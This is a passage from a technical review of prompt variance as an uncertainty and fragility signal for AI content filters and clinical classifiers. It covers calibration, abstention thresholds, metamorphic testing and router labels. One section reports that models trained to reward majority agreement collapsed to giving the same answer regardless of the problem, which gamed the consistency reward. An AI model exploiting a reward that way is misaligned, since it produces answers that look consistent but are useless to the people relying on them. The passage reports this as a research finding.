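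| Scorer | Runs per picture | NLL, UnsafeBench | ECE, UnsafeBench | NLL, HoliSafe-Bench | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated mean | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One calibrated template | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Calibrated mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

On UnsafeBench, the single template had a lower NLL than the calibrated mean for all seven models and used a fifteenth of the computation. On HoliSafe-Bench, the calibrated mean was better for six models and practically tied on the seventh, though about half of its average lead came from Gemma. A template picked for one dataset may do well partly because of quirks in that dataset, and averaging over 15 templates reduces their effect. But one external benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule.

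When the researchers chose the template and the correction together, the result beat the uncalibrated mean on 11 of 14 pairs. When they first picked the template with the lowest raw NLL and then calibrated it, the result beat that mean on only five or six, depending on the correction. For two of the models, the template with the lowest raw NLL ranked pictures worse than chance, and making its scores less extreme does not fix the ranking.

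With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change which pictures the filter withholds, but calibration that includes a shift can. With a = 1 and b = −1, a raw score of 0.73 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. An entropy rule would then withhold pictures with raw scores near 0.73 instead of those near 0.5, and the filter would publish pictures with raw scores between 0.5 and 0.73 that it used to block. Weng and colleagues compared abstention rules only on the uncalibrated mean, so it is unknown whether Platt scaling would widen or narrow entropy's lead over variance.

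### Learned weights for templates

Earlier work on prompt ensembles found that a single prompt can compete with an ensemble when labels are available. *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAPE, which paraphrases the template, reorders the answer options and averages the resulting predictions without training. According to Weng and colleagues, the CAPE study compared the ensemble with the average performance of individual prompts, which is the easier comparison. It also found that a single prompt, after temperature scaling on the dataset in question, could have a lower ECE than the untuned ensemble.

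Bayesian Prompt Ensembles, which Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from labelled validation data. The textbook Bayesian way to set such weights starts with equal weights and multiplies each by the probability that the template gave to all the true labels. After N examples, the weight of template k is proportional to

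exp(−N × NLL_k)

where NLL_k is the template's average NLL on those examples. This rule keeps several templates in play only when N is small. If two templates differ in NLL by 0.01, the better one has 2.7 times the weight after 100 examples and 22,000 times the weight after 1,000. On the 8,109 training pictures of the safety study, nearly all the weight for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma would go to the template that ranks pictures worse than chance. Fitting the weights to minimise the NLL of the weighted average itself would avoid this collapse, because a second template then earns weight by correcting the first one's confident mistakes.

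Later methods extend the idea. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) learn different weights for different clusters of images, which might suit a model that works better with one template for photographs and another for drawings. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the text of the prompt as the unknown parameter of a statistical model and uses a small training set to infer which prompts are plausible. Weng and colleagues did not test learned weights, so there is no direct comparison with the plain mean or the calibrated template on the safety benchmarks.

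### Training a model to predict errors

Variation across prompts might be more useful as one input to a trained error predictor than as a rule on its own. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, built such a predictor for models that return only text:

1. Ask each question several times without changing the prompt.
2. Ask it again after changing the prompt in four ways: translating it into French and back, reordering its sentences, repeating a sentence, and removing common words such as "the".
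3. For each kind of change, count how many different meanings the answers have and measure how much their wording overlaps.
4. On 1,000 questions with known answers, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these numbers whether the model's answer is correct.

Another input to the predictor measures whether parts of a long answer contradict each other. On four sets of questions with Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Flan-UL2 and GPT-4, the predictor's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than every baseline's in all 16 combinations of model and question set. The lead remained when the baselines could query the model equally often. But the predictor was trained on labelled questions of the same kind, while most of the baselines were fixed formulas, so some of the lead may come from the labels.

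The fitted coefficients give only a rough idea of which inputs mattered, because coefficients are unreliable when inputs overlap this much. Variation under the unchanged prompt ranked first in eight of the 16 combinations, reordering the sentences in four, paraphrasing in three and removing common words in one. Pedapati and colleagues did not refit the predictor without the reworded prompts, and they gave it no token probabilities. For GPT-4, asking the model how confident it was and averaging five replies gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for the predictor.

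*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to predict errors in content moderation. It does not reword the prompt, partly because running a model several times per item is expensive at scale. The model answers each moderation question with a number that means yes, no, too little evidence, or a policy that does not cover the case. A regression then predicts whether the answer is correct from the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" options. On a set of English texts, the regression predicted GPT-4o mini's errors with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal, but the gain for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini was under one point. For most models on this dataset, removing the token probabilities hurt the predictor more than removing any other type of signal.

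The study priced a review at 64% of the cost of a missed error, so escalating texts to reviewers saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. The published scores imply that the predictor roughly broke even for GPT-4o mini, since about 100 of the 148 answers it escalated (67%) were errors. Escalating on the gap between the two most likely answers found about 113 errors among 331 texts, so the reviews cost nearly twice what they saved. The paper reports a much larger benefit, with costs falling from $132 to $38, because its formula subtracts the cost of every error caught from a total that already excludes those errors. Since the final answers were yes or no, reversing all 148 escalated answers without any review would have left about 48 errors among them.

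Neither study shows whether prompt variation adds anything to confidence, since Pedapati and colleagues left out the probabilities and Bachar and colleagues left out the variation. A developer with labelled pictures and 15 scores for each could run the missing test by fitting

log-odds of an error = a + b × |logit of the mean score| + c × standard deviation

and comparing it on new pictures with the same model with c fixed at zero. The gain would probably be small, judging by Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations and the audio study, where disagreement added little or nothing to the other signals.

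### Confident errors need a different kind of signal

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) had more success with a second signal that does not depend on variation. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one set of trivia questions and two sets of medical and biomedical questions. One signal was semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among sampled answers. The other was a probe, a logistic regression that uses the model's internal activations for the question to predict whether its answer will be correct.

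Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to the trivia questions, both correct and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave these tied answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.84 for entropy, but for Llama 3.2 3B entropy did better, with 0.88 to the probe's 0.81. The rank correlations between the two signals were only 0.34 to 0.54. A second logistic regression that combined them generally gave better risk-coverage curves than entropy alone. The main exception was on the harder medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system reach its target error rates.

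The improvement mattered most at strict error targets. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy-based signal could bring the error rate down to 15% while leaving a useful share of the questions answered, and adding the probe made lower rates attainable. Prompt variance, like entropy, scores consistent wrong answers the same as consistent correct ones, so combining the two would not separate them. The probe helps because it draws on other information, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

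### A threshold with a guarantee

Whichever signal the operator uses, someone has to choose the threshold. Phillips and colleagues took the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate on a labelled set stayed within the target. On new data the true rate can be higher, because the labelled set is finite and the search favours thresholds that were lucky on it. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin that accounts for both problems:

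1. Choose a target error rate α, a tolerated chance of failure δ and a list of M candidate thresholds, before looking at any labels.
2. Collect labelled inputs from the same source as the future ones, and compute the uncertainty score and the correctness of the label for each.
3. For each candidate, count the n inputs that it would answer, find their error rate r and compute the upper bound r + √(ln(M/δ) / (2n)).
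4. Use the loosest candidate whose bound is at most α. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate at any one threshold exceeds its bound with probability at most δ/M. The probability that this happens for at least one of the M candidates is therefore at most δ, so the chosen threshold meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper's printed algorithm doesn't provide this guarantee, because it uses δ instead of δ/M and takes its candidate thresholds from the labelled scores themselves.

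The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, but a weak score reduces coverage. Suppose the picture filter has an error rate of 28%, the target is 25% and δ is 5%. The operator has 2,000 labelled pictures and ten candidate thresholds, set in advance so that the filter answers about 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the pictures. The table shows two hypothetical signals.

| Coverage | Error rate, stronger signal | Upper bound | Error rate, weaker signal | Upper bound |
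|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23.0% | 27.1% | 25.0% | 29.1% |
| 70% | 20.5% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| 60% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 20.5% | 25.6% |
| 40% | 13.0% | 18.8% | 19.0% | 24.8% |

With the stronger signal, the filter can answer 70% of the pictures, compared with only 40% with the weaker one under the same guarantee. A signal that ranks pictures at random would give a 28% error rate at every coverage level, and the procedure would most likely report that the target is unattainable.

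Shared errors can also make a target unattainable. On every pair in the safety study, individual prompts mislabelled at least 13% of the least variable tenth of inputs. With prompt variance as the signal and a target of 10%, the procedure would probably find no usable threshold for any of the seven models, however many labelled pictures the operator supplied.

Dong and Shinnou also give the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors. The difference is large when errors are rare. With ten candidates and δ at 5%, certifying an error rate of 5% takes 1,060 answered examples with no errors under the Hoeffding bound, and 104 under Clopper–Pearson.

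### Thresholds on new data

The guarantee also requires future inputs to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Weng and colleagues measured what can happen when they don't, though they tested a threshold for blocking, not for abstaining. For each model, they set the threshold on the UnsafeBench training pictures so that the filter would wrongly block at most 5% of safe pictures. On the UnsafeBench test pictures, filtering by the mean score wrongly blocked 6.0% of safe pictures on average. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same thresholds blocked 17.4% of safe inputs, and two ways of using a single template blocked 16.2% and 17.4%. The larger share of unsafe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench cannot explain the rise, because the rate counts only safe inputs. The models must have given higher scores to the safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench.

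Calibrated scores did no better. The calibrated template wrongly blocked 19.5% of safe inputs on HoliSafe-Bench, and the calibrated mean wrongly blocked 17.4%, the same as the uncalibrated mean. The two means gave the same result because Platt scaling moved the scores and the threshold together, which left every decision unchanged.

A stricter target would not have reliably fixed this. With thresholds set to wrongly block 1% of safe inputs, a filter using the mean score blocked an average of 5.3% of the safe HoliSafe-Bench inputs, but 0.1% with the smallest Qwen model and 14.2% with the largest. The share of unsafe inputs caught also fell from 41% to 17%. An operator who moves a filter to a new source of pictures therefore needs to label a sample from that source and reset the threshold.

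## Prompt variance as a test of fragility

When the filter blocks a picture, the operator can ask whether the decision is wrong and whether a different wording of the instruction would have reversed it. Prompt variance is one of several signals of error, and entropy is often a better one, but prompt variance is the best guide to fragility because it directly tests whether rewording the instruction changes the label.

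Suppose the operator publishes the labels from one template, runs the other 14 on 1,000 pictures, and calls a decision fragile if at least one of them reverses it. The decisions fall into four groups, shown here with made-up numbers:

| Decision | Example | Pictures | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | A beach photograph that every template labels safe | 560 | Publish it |
| Stable and wrong | A harmless photograph of kitchen knives that every template labels unsafe | 140 | Look for such errors by labelling a random sample and reading users' appeals |
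| Fragile and right | An advertisement for a hunting knife, which the filter blocks as the site's rules require | 180 | Keep the decision, and write the rule on weapons into the instruction |
| Fragile and wrong | A hunting knife in a museum case, which the filter blocks although the rules allow it | 120 | Reverse the decision, and write the rule into the instruction |

Without ground-truth labels, the operator knows only that 300 decisions are fragile and 700 are stable. Abstaining on the fragile ones would lower the error rate from 26% to 20%, but the classifier would have labeled 180 of the 300 pictures sent to the reviewer correctly. Flagging those 180 is still correct if the goal is to find decisions that depend on the wording.

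*Same Question, Different Answers* measures both the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording and the share that it answers correctly under at least one. In the example, these shares are 56% and 86%. In the paper's interpretation, a model that answers correctly under only some wordings has the knowledge but retrieves it inconsistently. This is reasonable for open-ended questions, which are hard to answer correctly by accident. It is not reasonable when there are only two labels, because some templates must be right whenever they disagree about a picture.

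### Why only one of the questions needs labels

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output in advance. One solution is metamorphic testing, introduced in 1998, which checks how outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of a number still knows that the number's negative must have the same square. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this idea to language classifiers with invariance tests, which change an input in a way that should not affect its label and check that the prediction stays the same.

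If two prompts ask for the same thing and produce different labels, at least one label is wrong. A tester can detect this error without knowing the right label, but can't tell from the comparison which label is wrong or whether matching labels are right.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tests changed the input text and kept the instruction fixed, but the logic is the same. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It first answered that this was undetermined, but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence did follow. The first answer was correct, but detecting the conflict did not require knowing that.

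The models failed 18% of the tests on average. Tests with labels found more faults, but 11% of the failures appeared only in the unlabelled tests. Cho and colleagues examined 937 failures by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. Most of the others came from the method's limits with natural language, such as paraphrases that changed the meaning. A fragility test therefore needs no labels, but someone still has to check that the prompts are equivalent.

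### Stability in clinical classifiers

Hospitals and software vendors often put different prompts around the same model, so a prompt that one team has checked may behave differently after another team edits it. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, studied this problem in systems that turn medical records into structured labels. They used three tasks:

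- deciding whether a patient's chart supports a clinician's instruction (applicability)
- deciding whether a model's response to such an instruction is correct by clinicians' standards (correctness)
- choosing one of six labels for the subtype of multiple sclerosis that a neurologist's note documents (MS subtype)

For each prompt, a language model wrote three paraphrases, and the researchers measured the flip rate against the original.

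The first experiment tested whether the margin under the original prompt could identify stable predictions. With MedGemma 4B on the applicability task, predictions that never flipped mostly had margins close to 1, and the typical margin was smaller where the flip rate was higher. But the rank correlation between margin and stability was only 0.204, with a p-value of 0.056. These figures imply a sample of about 90 inputs, which is too small to show whether the correlation is weak or absent. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study of a further-trained MedGemma, by contrast, entropy from a single run predicted flips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. How well confidence can replace a rewording test probably depends on the model and the task.

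The second experiment compared many prompts for Llama 3 70B on the applicability task. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the most accurate were unstable. Larger models tended to be more accurate and more stable, but choosing a good model did not guarantee a stable prompt.

The third experiment tried to improve stability directly, with an automatic loop:

1. Measure the current prompt's accuracy on labelled examples and its flip rate under three paraphrases.
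2. Collect the examples that flip often and those that the prompt misclassifies.
3. Show them to a language model and have it write new candidate prompts.
4. Score each candidate, and keep the best one if it improves on the current prompt.

The score was a weighted sum:

score = w_a × accuracy − w_s × flip rate

The researchers compared optimisation for accuracy alone (w_a = 1, w_s = 0) with joint optimisation (both weights 0.5). They ran each version three times on 50 examples per task, which gave these averages:

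| Task and model | Accuracy, optimised for accuracy | Accuracy, joint | Flip rate, optimised for accuracy | Flip rate, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.827 | 0.787 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Applicability, Llama-4 Maverick | 0.633 | 0.527 | 0.309 | 0.036 |
| Applicability, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.249 | 0.242 |
| Correctness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.089 | 0.018 |
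| Correctness, Llama-4 Maverick | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.229 | 0.169 |
| Correctness, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 | 0.533 | 0.453 | 0.262 |
| MS subtype, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| MS subtype, Llama-4 Maverick | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| MS subtype, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.171 | 0.156 |

Joint optimisation lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine cases and lowered accuracy in seven. On average across all nine, the flip rate was 0.134 instead of 0.208, and accuracy was 0.680 instead of 0.717. Llama-4 Maverick on applicability had the largest gain in stability and also the largest loss of accuracy, at more than ten percentage points.

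Several of the differences are too small to mean much. With 50 examples and three paraphrases, each run makes 150 comparisons, so the drop from 0.249 to 0.242 is about one label per run. The optimiser also appears to have chosen prompts using the same 50 examples that produced the final figures, which would make both versions look better than they are.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that a system could abstain on inputs that are both uncertain and sensitive to the prompt. They did not compare flip rates with errors, so their study supports measuring prompt stability but does not show whether the flip rate is a good abstention score.

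### Stability without correctness

On a task with two labels, a classifier that always gives the more common label never flips and is right at least half the time. Under joint optimisation, it would score at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Llama-4 Maverick's joint prompts averaged 0.246 on the applicability task, and joint prompts also scored below 0.25 in three of the other five two-label cases. In those four cases, a prompt that made the model ignore the medical record and always give the more common label would have scored higher.

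Maverick's low flip rate and near-50% accuracy on that task are consistent with it giving nearly every input the same label, but the published results don't show how often it gave each label. A safer design would set a minimum accuracy for each label and choose the most stable prompt that meets both minimums.

Training a model for consistency can produce this failure. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without true answers by sampling 32 solutions to each problem and rewarding those that matched the majority answer. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in training with true answers. On the largest problem set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. By then the model was giving the same final answer almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat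 and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under such a reward, since identical answers always match the majority.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar collapse on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, where a small model trained for self-consistency ended up choosing mostly one letter. Both studies rewarded agreement between repeated samples, but a model could also earn a reward for agreement between prompts by giving the same answer to every question.

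A model can also be stable because it relies on the question and makes little use of the image. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested for this with questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding. They counted a flip if any paraphrase changed the answer, then replaced the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's X-ray.

| Measure | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
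| Questions with a flip | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% |

The larger model flipped its answers half as often, but those answers also depended less on the X-ray. This could not be seen from accuracy, since the larger model was slightly more accurate on questions with verified labels, at 74.8% against 71.2%. Some answers should stay the same when the X-ray is blank, because a model that correctly finds nothing in a healthy patient's X-ray may also find nothing in a blank one. Still, part of the larger model's stability may come from a tendency to give certain answers regardless of the image.

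*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same combination in models that analyze microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing left the accuracy of all four systems unchanged within the margin of error but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. The most stable system, SlideChat, did about as well on one benchmark when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one.

An operator can run the same check on the picture filter by replacing each picture with a blank one or with another chosen at random. If the labels rarely change after the swap, a low flip rate is no reason for confidence.

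### Checking and repairing prompts

A developer can measure fragility once, before releasing a prompt, whereas abstaining on prompt variance means running every template on every future picture. Weng and colleagues needed only about half an hour on eight A100 graphics processors to run all 15 templates for one model on one benchmark. They suggest using the spread of scores to find cases to inspect for sensitivity to wording.

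Century Health, where Kolbeinsson and colleagues work, now measures flip rates whenever it updates a prompt or evaluates a new model for its clinical system. Prompts with high flip rates get an extra review before release. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, likewise recommends repeating such tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and watching for changes in the failure rate. Tracking changes makes sense because some false alarms are unavoidable, and a fixed set of tests should produce a similar number each time.

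The trend is meaningful only if the set of rewordings stays the same. In *PSF-Med*, MedGemma 4B flipped its answer at least once on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% of questions with five. The type of paraphrase mattered even more. Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers, while rewording how the question asked whether a finding was present, as in "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%.

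Examining fragile inputs can also help identify what to repair. Among MedGemma 4B's flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan noticed that casual questions tended to get a "yes" and formal ones a "no". For example, the model answered "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but "no" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" When they rewrote questions in a single form, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", the share with a flip fell from 15.6% to 12.4% and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points.

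Using one standard form makes the answers more repeatable, but a different standard form might have produced different answers. For the picture filter, adding the missing rule about weapons would be better than choosing one of the existing wordings, because the rule provides a basis for choosing a label. The developer should then check the flip rate and the accuracy on labelled pictures, since the new instruction may have made the filter consistently wrong.

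### Fragile labels for routing between models

The same test can expose unreliable training data. A router is a program that sends each query to one of several language models, ideally the cheapest one that can answer it. Developers often train routers on labels that record which model did best on each query, based on a single answer from each model. If rewording a query changes which model does best, the router may be learning from a chance result.

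Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how often the best model for a query changes from one sample to another. They took 200 queries from each of three datasets, rewrote each query five ways and sampled five answers to every version from six models. The best model changed for 97% of the GPQA science questions, 66.5% of the reading-comprehension questions and 64.5% of the mathematics problems. These rates are high partly because they include any change in the best model, and several of the six models will often be equally good.

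On the science and mathematics questions, repeated sampling added more variance than rewriting the prompt did, but on the reading questions rewriting added slightly more (0.043 against 0.035). A test of routing labels therefore has to include both rewritten prompts and repeated samples.

Lai and colleagues trained routers on averages over the repeated answers instead, with this score for each model:

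score = mean quality − λ × mean cost − β × standard deviation of quality

This generally led to better routing than single answers. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, also reports better routing decisions from repeated evaluations with Qwen2.5 models on GPQA. Penalising variation is safer here than in the clinical optimiser's score because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mean quality of zero. The method still needs known correct answers to measure quality.

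### A test for abstention

Prompt variance may still be a good abstention signal for a particular task, but checking this takes labelled data, often a lot of it. Suppose an operator has 2,000 labelled pictures and wants to withhold 10%. Variance and entropy each select 200, of which 100 are the same. The classifier mislabelled 45 of the 100 pictures selected only by variance and 50 of the 100 selected only by entropy. Using entropy therefore lowers the error rate on the retained pictures by 0.28 percentage points more than using variance, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.5 to +1.0 points. With 20,000 pictures and the same proportions, the interval would just exclude zero.

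The following procedure builds on the comparison by Weng and colleagues:

1. Fix the predictor and the coverage. Decide whether the filter will publish the labels of one prompt or those of the mean score, and what share of the pictures reviewers can handle. Compare all signals on those labels at that coverage.
2. Label a random sample of pictures from the source that the filter will serve. Keep it separate from the data used to write prompts or calibrate scores.
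3. Check that all templates ask for the same thing and offer the same labels, and remove any that are faulty. Then compute three signals for each picture: the standard deviation of its scores, the entropy of the mean and the margin of a single good prompt (the published one, if there is one). Add a random ranking as a baseline, and break ties at random.
4. Compare the retained error of the signals, with an interval for each difference. To get the intervals, resample the pictures with replacement several thousand times and recompute the differences. Weng and colleagues did this for NLL and ECE, but they reported the abstention results as counts of wins and plotted error curves.
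5. Count the shared errors, since a rule based on disagreement cannot get below the error rate among pictures with unanimous labels. A rule based on the standard deviation can do so only if errors are rarer among the least variable of those pictures.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second prompt pool, written by a different person or model. An advantage that disappears came from the choice of templates.
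7. Repeat it on pictures from another source without changing the thresholds, and check the coverage as well as the error. MedGemma 27B changed 10.6% of its answers under paraphrase on X-rays from Boston and 17.8% on X-rays from Valencia, so a fixed threshold could send far more cases to reviewers in one hospital than in another. Also reweight the labelled sample to match the share of unsafe pictures expected in use, which may be far below the roughly 40% in the safety benchmarks.
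8. Use variance for abstention only if its advantage holds up in steps 4 to 7. If it merely ties with the margin of a single prompt, use the margin, and save the other templates for testing new versions of the instruction.
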